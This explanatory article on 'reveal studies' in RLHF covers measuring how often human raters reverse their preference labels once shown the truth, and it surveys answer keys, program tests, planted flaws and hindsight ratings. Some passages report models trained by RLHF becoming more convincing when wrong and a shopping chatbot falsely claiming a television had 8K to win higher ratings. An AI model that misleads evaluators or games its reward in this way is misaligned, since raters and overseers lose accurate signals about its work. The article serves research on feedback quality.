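# Showing raters the truth after they have judged: how to measure reversed preferences and what they say about mistaken labels

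## What a reveal study is and what it can settle

A reveal study is an experiment on the human judgments that developers use to train AI models. People compare two responses from a model and say which is better. The researcher then shows them something they may not have known, such as the correct answer, a bug in the code or the outcome for a customer who took the advice. They then choose again. The aim is to distinguish choices people made because they had missed something from choices that reflected what they wanted.

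Each of these judgments, called a preference label, records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, the rater, thought was better. Developers collect labels because nobody can write human values down as a formula for a computer to maximise, and because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. A reward model learns from many labels to predict which response people would prefer, and gives each response a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then adjusts the chatbot, which researchers call the policy, until its responses score highly.

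This process preserves very little of the rater's thinking. Even when raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, developers commonly keep only which response they preferred when training the reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) lists what an analyst typically finds in a dataset: the prompt, the responses and the label. The rater's reason is missing, so someone who overlooked an error and someone who saw it and did not mind leave identical records.

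### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user asks how to care for a snake plant. Response A is friendly and well laid out, covers light and temperature, and recommends watering every day. Response B is two plain lines, one of which says to let the soil dry out between waterings. Only B is right about watering. A rater who has never owned a snake plant picks A. The label goes into the dataset, and training on it slightly raises the reward model's scores for friendly, full answers and also for advice to water daily.

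Later, the researcher shows the rater the same two responses, explains that snake plants need to dry out between waterings and that A gets this wrong, and asks again which response is better. That explanation is the reveal, and the fact it conveys is the ground truth. Because the fact counts against the response the rater chose, the rater's original choice is a conflicted label. If the rater switches to B, that is a reversal. The rater may also stay with A, perhaps thinking that the fuller answer serves a beginner better and that the beginner will soon learn about the watering.

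People easily miss errors like this one. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, on snake plants, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong answers were badly wrong, and the one about the drug gave five times the usual starting dose. Yet on a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated the wrong answers 3.63 on average and the right ones 3.78. Style is part of the reason. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores under-represent factual errors, and that an assertive tone strongly biases people's judgments of whether a text is factual.

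Not every comparison allows a reveal. Two poems about a goldfish may not differ on any facts, and Lambert points out that the chosen response in preference data is often only the better of the two, so both can be wrong.

### Mistakes and value-based choices

The definition of a mistake comes from economics. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied people who broke axioms, which are general rules of consistent choice such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C". They count a violation as a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding the full implications of the axiom and of their own choices. The same definition can be applied to raters by replacing the axiom with a fact about the response. A rater's choice is then a mistake if the rater would not keep it after understanding the relevant facts, and value-based if they would.

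Under this definition, the rater sets the standard. Picking the response with the bad watering advice is a mistake only if the rater, knowing the advice was bad, would rather have picked the other. Nielsen and Rehbeck say they are agnostic about where mistakes come from, so inattention, haste and random slips all qualify. The definition depends on what a person would do with full understanding, which nobody can observe directly. The second choice is evidence about this, but it is weaker evidence if the rater skimmed the reveal or did not believe it.

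Reveal studies of chatbot ratings usually lack one feature of the lottery experiment. Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked participants whether they wanted to follow each axiom, so a participant who later violated an axiom they had chosen to follow had made two conflicting decisions. Raters usually haven't committed to accuracy in this way, so a rater who stays with A after the reveal doesn't contradict anything they said earlier.

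A reveal can separate the two kinds of choice because a label reflects both beliefs and values, and the reveal is meant to change only the beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) shows how beliefs affect labels, using pairs of videos from a driving simulator. In each pair, one video showed a self-driving car moving fast, in a way that could lead to a collision if the car made an error, and the other showed slower, safer driving. When the experimenters changed what participants believed about the car's abilities, the participants' preferences changed too. An analyst who saw only the labels could easily have mistaken this for a difference in how much people care about safety.

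Some labels reflect neither a mistake nor the rater's values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often answer without holding any preference, because the task demands an answer, or form one on the spot from whatever is salient. In their analysis of existing datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A rater who clicked at random had no preference to keep or reverse, and the reveal may give them their first reason to prefer either answer. Sorting labels into mistakes and values therefore works best when raters had some reason for their original choice.

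### The four possible outcomes

The first choice either agrees or conflicts with the ground truth, and the rater then keeps it or changes it.

| First choice | Kept after the reveal | Changed after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the ground truth | The rater knew the fact, or chose for some other reason and landed on the correct response anyway. | The truth gave no reason to move. Suggests a weak preference, a misread message or a slip. |
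| Conflicts with the ground truth | Suggests a value-based choice. Disbelief, inattention or reluctance to back down can look the same. | A reversal. Suggests a mistake. Deference to the researcher or plain wavering can look the same. |

The reversal rate, R, is the number of reversals divided by the number of conflicted labels, so it uses only the bottom row. In an invented study with 1,000 labels, 300 conflict with the ground truth. If raters reverse 180 of those, R is 180/300, or 60%.

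The share of conflicted labels that were mistakes may differ from 60%, because some of the 180 raters who switched would have changed their minds without any reveal, and some of the 120 who stayed put had made a mistake and failed to correct it. In the top row, if 35 of the 700 raters who were right also switch, then 5% of choices moved for no good reason. The true rate of wavering is probably higher, since those raters had just learned they were right. People can be surprisingly unaware of changes to their own choices. When Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded preferences, 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Estimating the share of mistakes from R therefore requires control groups and some arithmetic.

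### Why the difference matters

A model trained with RLHF may give advice that is confident, well formatted and wrong. The cause could be what raters value, what they failed to notice, or, later in training, how the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and each of these needs an almost entirely different fix.

If raters knew about the errors and preferred the response anyway, fact-checking will not change their labels, and the developer has to decide whether to train on that preference. One option is to instruct raters to put correctness first, as *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) did. Its annotators had the reference answer and were told to use length, fluency and formatting only to break ties. This produces accurate labels, but it overrules how the raters themselves would weigh correctness against other qualities, and a developer should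 know when that is happening.

If raters chose a wrong answer because they didn't notice the error, they need better information. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data, and recommends fact-checking, expert labels and retrieval of supporting documents. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) go further in *RLHS* by showing evaluators the simulated consequences of advice before asking for feedback.

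A third possibility is that the labels are sound and the problem is reward hacking. A reward model only approximates raters' preferences, so a policy under heavy optimisation can drift towards responses that score well but that no rater would choose. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) identifies two remedies, a reward model that generalises better from its training data and regularisation, which limits how far training may push the policy. Relabelling the data would waste money in this case. A reveal study examines the labels and not the reward model, so it can support this explanation only by ruling out the others.

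Developers already correct labels without knowing whether they are fixing mistakes or overriding sincere preferences. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on two public datasets and then flipped every label the model disagreed with, 25% of the labels in one and 20% in the other. Training on the flipped labels raised scores from 51.0 to 55.7 on the first dataset and from 59.4 to 60.2 on the second, so many of the flips were probably improvements. But nobody asked the raters, and a reward model that has learned what most people like can't distinguish a sincere minority taste from an oversight, so the procedure flips both.

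### Rater error and the economists' "preference reversal"

The reversal rate (R) is easy to confuse with the rater error rate, which is the share of all choices that disagree with the ground truth. In the invented study above, the rater error rate is 300/1,000, or 30%. A second group of raters could have the same error rate but an R of 10%. The error rate therefore doesn't distinguish the first group, who mostly overlooked the errors, from the second, who mostly did not care about them. Its name is also unfortunate, because the rate includes value-based choices, which are not errors.

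Audits of preference data usually measure something close to the rater error rate. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), a collection of human votes on AI-written programs, two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 conversations and voted again without seeing the original votes. They agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. But they agreed with each other only 83.2% of the time, so some of the 14% to 20% disagreement with the original voters must come from taste, or from differences in how each person tried out the program, rather than from voter error. Nobody showed the original voters what the experts had seen and asked whether it changed their minds.

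"Preference reversal" has an older, different meaning in economics and psychology. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, set up a game in a Las Vegas casino where players chose between pairs of bets with equal expected value. In one pair, the first bet offered a 9-in-12 chance of winning 10 chips (and otherwise losing 2), and the second offered a 3-in-12 chance of winning 73 (and otherwise losing 15). Both are worth 7 chips on average. Later the players named a selling price for each bet separately. Among the favourable pairs, players had picked the safer bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they put a higher price on the riskier one. The proposed explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount to be won and adjusting it too little.

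The form of the question changed between the choice and the price, but those players learned nothing new. A reveal study should instead keep the form fixed and change the information. If raters first choose between two responses and afterwards score each one out of ten, the casino effect can produce "reversals" that have nothing to do with learning the truth.

### What evidence exists

A full reveal study of ordinary RLHF comparisons would have raters choose between two responses, show them the truth, and have the same raters choose between them again, with a control group that is not shown the truth. Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no such study, only experiments that each leave out at least one of these parts. The searches did not cover medical databases or the wider web, so a full study may exist.

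The largest of these studies is by Warren and colleagues. Participants rated a chatbot after seeing a single answer, then learned whether the answer was correct and rated the chatbot again. Before the reveal, trust in chatbots that had answered correctly was 0.08 standard deviations higher than trust in those that had not. Afterwards the gap was 1.94 standard deviations. So telling people the truth can change their opinions a great deal. But participants had no second answer to switch to, and because all of them got the reveal, the study can't show how much ratings would have changed without it. Liang and colleagues also collected ratings. Buyers' satisfaction with a shopping assistant trained by ordinary RLHF fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5 once they had learned whether the product met their needs. Neither result can be converted into a reversal rate, because a person can think much less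 of a response and still prefer it to the alternative.

Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, did ask for choices, but disclosed the truth beforehand. They told 71 participants which of two responses about a recent event was false, and that in the other ChatGPT admitted it might not know. Participants preferred the false response in 247 of 355 comparisons (69.6%). This is the best sign so far that many conflicted labels might survive a reveal, but it is limited because the honest response contained no answer, and preferring a false answer to none is different from preferring it to a true one. In their feedback, the same participants rated accurate responses as more important than confident, inaccurate ones.

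*VariErr NLI* (2024) comes closest to the purpose of a reveal study, though it doesn't involve chatbots. In a standard language task, four annotators labelled 500 items for how one sentence bears on the truth of another and wrote down their reasons. In a second round, they saw all 1,933 anonymized pairs of label and reason, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers used these judgments to tell errors from legitimate differences in interpretation. The second round showed annotators what their colleagues had thought, but no correct answer.

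## Choosing the comparisons and the truth to show

A reveal study needs pairs of responses that differ on a fact, and a researcher who knows that fact better than the raters did. Many comparisons in an ordinary preference dataset are unsuitable. The usable ones meet three conditions.

Someone must have established the truth independently of the rater. A majority vote among other raters does not qualify, because they read the same two responses and may have missed the same error. Telling a rater that most people preferred B also puts social pressure on them without giving them any facts about plants.

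Each comparison must involve a fact the rater could have missed. If the user's prompt already mentions that the soil should dry out between waterings, a rater who picked the advice to water daily either skimmed the prompt or did not care, and will learn little from seeing the fact again. A researcher can check whether people miss the error by showing the responses to a separate group and asking whether the statement in question is true. The group should be separate because asking the raters themselves before they choose would draw their attention to the error.

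The fact must also count against one response more than the other. If both responses get the watering wrong, a message that mentions only A's error misleads the rater. The error should also be large enough to affect the choice. A misspelt Latin name in A is a real error that a rater could easily miss, but hardly anyone would switch because of it, so staying with A shows almost nothing about how much a rater values accuracy.

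The facts shown to raters usually come from answer keys, program tests, flaws the researcher planted, or expert findings. A researcher can also wait to see how a response's advice turns out, though outcomes depend partly on luck.

### Answer keys

An answer key, a list of correct answers to a set of questions, is easy to apply and treats every rater alike. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used known answers to measure how often people accept wrong outputs, with small models that are now long out of date. In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument. They had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. The key came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task,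 ten students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The key for this task came from a set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

Evaluators reported their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. It rose sharply after RLHF:

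| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A confidence scale helps a reveal study distinguish guesses from firm judgments, but the payment scheme can distort the answers. In the programming task, a correct judgment made with full confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1, while an answer of 50% earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether the program worked would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence. Wen and colleagues intended to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn against reading the scores as probabilities.

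The evaluators saw each question only once, since a second encounter might have made them better at it. Nobody showed them the correct answer afterward and asked whether they stood by their judgment. This matters little in this experiment, because the evaluators' job was to find the correct answer and they earned more for doing so, so accepting a wrong one was almost certainly a mistake. Raters who compare chatbot responses have no such instruction, so a study of them has to show them the truth and ask whether they stand by their choice.

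Researchers later re-ran the code from the training half of the study and criticized it in detail. They found that the reward model in the reading task never received the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model being trained was given a shortened passage that, by GPT-4o's assessment, lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The critics gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model that could fit it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text was not its only cause. They examined only one of the study's three setups and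 did not repeat the human evaluation.

The original team replied that flawed reward models were part of the design, because people with little time cannot check a long article either. They added that popular training software often truncates text, and that the training had neither prompted the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

The critique weakens the case that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers this much more convincing. But evaluators already accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs before RLHF, and the critique has little effect on those figures. People working under a time limit miss errors often enough that a reveal study would have plenty of conflicted labels to work with.

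### When the key is wrong

Answer keys can contain errors even when leading experts write them about their own research. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, who supplied answers that were easy to verify and hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially scored nearly 90%, according to Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). Its final score was 49 out of 50, after several answers first marked wrong were found to be right. According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model maintained that the humans were wrong when the researchers showed it the reference answers, and several of the physicists then found small mistakes in their own calculations. Two other problems had not fully specified a convention, so Chandra and colleagues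 widened the key to accept the conventions the models had used.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same trouble in a larger audit of six published sets of physics problems. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by a leading model, each in the reviewer's own subfield. Only 19 were real errors. In 194 cases the question or the reference answer was defective, and in 95 the grading software had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as (√6/18)P. One defective question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two conventions to use, though their results differ by a factor of four.

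A small share of errors in the key can become a large share of the cases in which a rater and the key disagree. Suppose the key favours the wrong response in a share e of comparisons, and raters pick the truly better response with probability a, whether or not the key is right. Among the labels that appear to conflict with the truth, the share in which the key is at fault is then

ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

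If the key is wrong 5% of the time and raters are right 80% of the time, 1,000 comparisons produce 190 conflicts in which the rater is wrong and 40 in which the key is wrong, so the key is at fault in 17% of conflicts. If raters are right 95% of the time, the key is at fault in half. This helps to explain why so few of the apparent errors in the physics audit were real. The model was strong, so most of its disagreements with the key came from errors in the key.

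Errors in the answer key are especially damaging in a reveal study because the researcher presents them to raters as fact. A rater who chose correctly may defer to the key and switch, and the researcher will then count the switch as a corrected mistake. If the rater knows better and keeps the correct choice, the researcher will count it as a preference for a wrong answer.

*PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, has a sensible rule for such disputes. When an answer disagrees with the reference, the scorers check both against the conditions in the question, and look for errors in the question or the reference before they blame the model. When one question allowed two readings of a derivative, they accepted both, provided the answer stated its convention and used it consistently. A reveal study can apply the same rule before any rater sees the key, and drop comparisons in which each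 response is right on some fair reading of the prompt.

AI models can help find the faults, but how much depends on the model. For *Physics* (2025), a set of university-level problems, researchers looked for cases where two fairly small models from the same family agreed on an answer that differed from the key. They re-derived the answers to 122 such problems and confirmed six errors in the key. Models from one family probably share many mistakes, so their agreement was weak evidence. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, physicists reviewed 98 questions, all from one set, that a much stronger model had failed on every attempt, and found 86 defective.

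Reviewing only the disputed answers introduces bias, because it removes the errors that create false conflicts but leaves those that make a wrong choice look right. A researcher who sends disputed comparisons to an expert should therefore include a random sample of undisputed ones.

### Program tests

For computer code, researchers can establish the truth by running tests on the program. The tests give the same result every time, and a rater can watch one fail, which is more persuasive than a researcher's word. They also catch errors that people overlook. The evaluators in the programming task above typically wrote only a few simple tests of their own, and after RLHF some incorrect programs passed all of those.

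A test result does not always show whether a program is correct. *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 software tasks that people had reviewed by hand, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped using it partly because some tests rejected programs that worked. Among 138 tasks that one of its models did not consistently solve, OpenAI found material problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4%. The company recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken as well.

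Tests often fail working programs because they check for details the task didn't specify, such as a particular function name or error message. Suppose a rater picks program A, which does what the user asked, but program B does better on the tests. Telling the rater that A "failed the tests" would be accurate but misleading. The researcher should run each failing test by hand, confirm that the failure would matter to the user, and tell the rater what goes wrong, such as "this program crashes if the list is empty".

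A program can also pass every test and still be hard to read or maintain. A rater who prefers a clear program with one bug to an opaque program with none may be making a sensible choice, particularly if the bug is easy to fix. The reveal should therefore present the test result as one of the facts for the rater to weigh.

### Planted flaws

Instead of looking for errors, the researcher can plant them by changing something in a sound response. The researcher then knows exactly what is wrong and where, can decide how serious each error is, and can make close comparisons, such as the same answer with and without the error. But artificial errors may not resemble natural ones. *VariErr NLI* cites earlier work in which errors inserted into a dataset proved easy to spot, and if every rater notices a flaw while judging, the researcher has nothing to reveal afterward.

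In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) developed a careful way to plant errors for a study of AI judges. They began with questions and the source passages needed to answer them. An AI model picked one claim the answer depended on and changed it in every passage that contained it. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%. Other models answered the questions from the altered passages, and AI judges then checked the answers against the originals.

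Each alteration had to pass five checks:

- The new value is of the same type as the old one and fits the grammar.
- A faithful answer would change because of it.
- All the rewritten passages support the new claim and none still supports the old one.
- No trace of the original value remains in the altered passages.
- The original passages contradict the new claim.

Of 300 alterations, 275 passed. One that failed changed "two" to "seventeen" in a passage about past upgrades to a cryptocurrency, a detail the answer did not depend on. A reveal study could use the same checks with little change. The most useful is the requirement that the answer depend on the altered claim, because it excludes flaws that give a rater no reason to change their mind.

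The same experiment shows that checking for a planted flaw can measure something different from what the judge was asked to assess. Selvam and Ghosh recorded whether each answer had adopted the planted claim, while the judges' task was to flag any factual error. A flag on an answer that had avoided the planted claim counted as an apparent false alarm. A human reviewer examined 25 of these and found no genuine false alarm. In 22 the judge had found another real error, in two the record of whether the answer had adopted the claim was wrong, and one was unclear. One answer, for instance, had avoided the false claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the commission with the effects of an accounting rule issued by a different body. The review relied on one person and aimed to learn why the alarms occurred, so it does not estimate how common false alarms are. Even if the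 25 cases were a random sample, finding no genuine false alarm among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

A rater comparing two chatbot responses may prefer response A, where the researcher planted an error, because response B contains a different error that the researcher missed. If the researcher then reveals only A's error and the rater stays with A, the researcher will wrongly conclude that the rater cares little about accuracy, when accuracy was the reason for the choice. To help prevent this, someone should check both responses for other errors before the study begins, and raters should write down a reason with their first choice.

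### Expert findings

Many responses have no answer key and cannot be run as programs. To check medical advice or a summary of a contract, the researcher has to ask an expert. Experts can judge free text and catch errors that nobody anticipated, but they are expensive and they disagree, as the two programmers who checked the votes in *BigCodeArena* often did.

Part of that disagreement is taste, so the expert should supply a fact rather than a verdict. A rater who is told "The usual starting dose is a fifth of what response A recommends" can weigh that fact against A's other qualities. If raters were told "A doctor preferred B", their reversals would mostly measure deference to doctors.

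*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) describes a good procedure for collecting expert findings. The researchers checked labels in four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. Several AI models labelled a sample of 160 examples from each dataset. Wherever the models disagreed with the original label, two experts judged the example separately, in shuffled order and without seeing either label, then discussed the cases on which they differed. The researchers found errors in 6.2% to 21.2% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. One mistaken label marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a source that called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016.

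Hiding the earlier labels matters because an expert who knows which response the rater chose may look harder for faults in it. Nahum and colleagues assumed the original label was correct whenever the AI models agreed with it, so they missed errors that people and models shared, and their estimated error rates are probably too low. The models were useful for finding labels to check but a poor substitute for the experts. When the models disagreed with the original label, the experts sided with the models in only 28% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the models disagreed with more than 95% confidence in their own label, the original label was wrong in over two-thirds of cases.

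### Comparisons with several defensible answers

Some questions have no single right answer, so a message announcing one would be false. The two-round method of *VariErr NLI* suits these cases because it shows raters people's reasons instead of a correct answer.

In the first round, the four annotators decided whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false, or leaves it open. They could choose more than one label for an item, giving a one-sentence reason for each. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the 500 items. At least a month later, they judged these pairs of label and reason, including their own, by answering yes, no or "I don't know".

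In one item, the first sentence was that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had called this a contradiction because the first sentence gave the price as 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Two others had pointed out that it gave only the lowest price, which leaves the highest open. In the second round, the first annotator rejected their own reason, but two of their three colleagues still accepted it. An answer can therefore remain defensible to others after the person who gave it has rejected it.

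Annotators upheld 88.57% of their own pairs. Agreement among them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35 before the second round and 0.50 after the researchers removed the pairs that annotators had not upheld as their own. It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only the pairs that most colleagues accepted. That last figure is partly circular, because the colleagues' approval decided which labels remained. Even then, items had 1.28 labels on average, so some of the disagreement was apparently legitimate.

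The error rate depends heavily on what one counts:

| Unit | Total | Failed | Rate | Counts as failed if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of label and reason | 1,933 | 221 | 11.4% | its author did not uphold it |
| Distinct label for an item | 878 | 129 | 14.7% | its authors upheld none of the reasons for it |
| Item | 500 | 188 | 37.6% | an author did not uphold at least one of its pairs |

The rate for items is more than three times the rate for pairs because each item had nearly four pairs and counts as a failure if any of them fails. If every pair had an independent 11.4% chance of failing, about 37% of items would contain at least one failure, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Similarly, if four raters judge each comparison and 10% of labels are mistakes, about 34% of comparisons will contain a mistake. An error rate is hard to use if the study doesn't give its unit, because a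 developer who trains on individual labels needs the 10% figure, while one who plans to send every affected comparison back for review needs the 34% figure.

Colleagues' opinions were a limited substitute for asking the annotators who assigned the labels. When the researchers ranked labels by how little support they had from colleagues, the original annotators had rejected only 47 of the 100 least supported. Experts can establish that a response contains an error, but researchers have to ask the raters themselves whether they would withdraw their choice.

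To use the method for chatbot responses, a researcher would ask several raters to choose a response and give a reason, wait some weeks, and then show each of them all the reasons. Some judgments will change because of the passage of time or the influence of other people's opinions, and *VariErr NLI* had no control group to separate these effects from better understanding. Its items also came from a pool of sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the share of errors in ordinary data could be quite different.

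### Drawing the sample

A reveal study should start from a random sample of the comparisons it is meant to describe. Looking only where errors are likely is a good way to clean a dataset quickly, but it gives a poor estimate of the error rate. For example, the physicists who reviewed four of the six problem sets for Ansari and colleagues saw only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. This made good use of their time but left faults in the other questions undetected.

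The sample should include choices that the truth supports. If researchers return only to labels that conflict with the truth, raters soon work out that being asked again means they were wrong, and some will switch before reading the explanation. Researchers also need the supported choices to measure wavering.

A random sample may contain too few serious errors to study. The researcher can include extra serious errors, provided the analysis restores the original proportions. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 conflicted labels, of which 1,800 involve minor errors and 200 involve serious ones. The researcher re-asks raters about 200 of each and finds that they reverse 40% of the minor cases and 80% of the serious ones. Pooling the 400 answers gives a reversal rate of 60%. Weighting each group by its size in the dataset gives (1,800 × 40% + 200 × 80%) / 2,000, or 44%.

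A single reversal rate can hide the effect of a flaw's severity. Raters who keep a friendly response after learning that it gets a date wrong may well abandon one that recommends a dangerous dose. If reversals rise steadily with severity, raters are probably weighing accuracy against other qualities. A flat rate may mean that raters didn't understand the messages about the flaws, or that they are switching out of politeness. Experts should grade the severity of each flaw before the study, without seeing the raters' choices. Planted flaws allow a stricter test because the researcher can vary the size of one error in an otherwise identical response and assign the versions to raters at random. However, larger errors are also easier to notice, so raters who initially choose a badly flawed response may be unusually careless or indifferent to accuracy. The groups being compared can therefore differ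 in more than the severity of the error they saw.

The number of conflicted labels limits the precision of the result. With 300 conflicted labels and a reversal rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. With 30, it is about 17.5. Both figures assume that the labels are independent, and the margins are wider if a few raters or comparisons supply most of the labels.

Finally, the researcher should publish how many comparisons dropped out at each stage and why. Selvam and Ghosh report that they started with 2,366 questions, found 1,723 that met their conditions, selected 300 and kept the 275 that passed every check. In a reveal study, the largest loss will usually come at the start, when the researcher removes comparisons for which nobody can establish a relevant fact. These include most creative writing and much personal advice, where raters' values may matter most.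 Limited access to experts narrows the range further. Ansari and colleagues could review only 56 of the 70 challenges in one set for lack of specialists, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their problems reflect whom they knew and which fields produce checkable answers. A reversal rate from medical questions with a clear answer therefore does not apply to poems, or to medical questions on which doctors disagree. It also cannot cover errors that the researchers failed to find, which may be the hardest for raters to notice as well.

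## Showing raters how the advice turned out

Some advice proves good or bad only when somebody follows it. A recommended television may not suit the buyer, a program may not run on the user's own files, and the recipient of a drafted apology may not accept it. For responses like these, the ground truth is what happens when the user acts on the response, and the reveal is a report of that outcome.

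### Ratings that contain a forecast

A rater who scores shopping advice at the end of a chat has to guess how the purchase will go. Liang and colleagues call the result the foresight value. In simplified notation,

foresight value = E[U | what the rater believes after the chat],

where U is the benefit the user eventually gets and E is the average over the outcomes the rater thinks possible. The chat itself shapes those beliefs, so a chatbot can earn a higher rating by raising expectations, with no gain to the user. Ratings given after the outcome are much harder to inflate in this way, because no amount of persuasion changes a television's resolution.

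One simulated customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Sets at $1,438 and $1,860 had 8K. A chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the chat recommended a third set at $1,010 and claimed it had 8K, although the product data gave no resolution for it. The customer bought it. In another run, a model trained on immediate ratings ended up scoring mostly 5 out of 5, but the average benefit to its simulated customers was −0.71, on a scale where −1 means buying something unsuitable and 0 means buying nothing.

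### The shopping experiment

To test this on people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. They drew ten shopping scenarios at random from a set of 1,200. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings (the RLHF model) and ten used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome (the hindsight model). Both were versions of a small model that is now long out of date. Each person took part once, in a session of about five minutes:

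1. The participant saw a list of products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution.
2. They asked the chatbot about that feature or about the price, and got an answer that the researchers had generated in advance. A second round let them ask what they had skipped.
3. They bought one of the products or left without buying.
4. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.
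5. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Non-buyers learned nothing new.
6. Everyone rated their satisfaction again.
7. Buyers kept the product or returned it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Average result | RLHF model | Hindsight model |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Benefit to the participant | −0.16 | 0.43 |

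The benefit score works as in the simulations, and a suitable purchase earns up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. The first ratings did not show that one chatbot served people much worse than the other. Among users of the RLHF model, these ratings did not correlate significantly with the benefit. After the disclosure, the average rating fell by more than a point and the standard deviation grew from 0.94 to 1.55, as one would expect if the ratings from buyers of suitable and unsuitable products had diverged.

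### Mistakes, but hardly values

The experiment is good at detecting mistakes because the researchers gave participants their goals. Someone who had to find an 8K television and bought a 4K one has failed at the task and should obviously return it. For the same reason, the experiment shows very little about values. A participant who privately considers 8K a waste of money had to act as if it were essential, and one who kept an unsuitable television may just not have cared about an imaginary purchase. To measure values too, a study should let people shop for something they want and ask them before the chat how much each feature matters.

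The study had no randomly chosen group that rated twice without a disclosure. Non-buyers rated twice without one, but they had selected themselves by declining to buy, and Liang and colleagues do not report their ratings separately. The mean and spread of the benefit scores imply that non-buyers were at most about 22% of the RLHF model's users, and that roughly half of its users bought something unsuitable. Satisfaction among buyers therefore probably fell by more than the average suggests. The average rating from the hindsight model's users barely changed, which suggests that answering the same question twice doesn't by itself lower ratings by a point. But most of the buyers in that group received good news, which could have hidden a general decline.

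The regret figure is not a reversal rate either, because a return undoes a purchase rather than a preference between two responses. The published results also don't separate returns of unsuitable products from returns of suitable ones. A second study by the same team came closer to ordinary preference labelling. Thirty people per scenario talked to the chatbots of two shops and then chose the shop they preferred. It would have been a reveal study if the team had then told participants how each purchase turned out and asked them to choose again.

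### Asking users again two days later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who used a chatbot for their own purposes with a browser extension installed for two weeks. When a conversation concerned a topic such as homework, shopping or travel, the extension prompted the user to rate it on several five-point scales. If the user later opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, the extension showed the conversation again and prompted the user for new ratings. Users rated 71 of the 182 conversations both times, on average 44 hours apart.

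| Quality rated | Rose | Fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |

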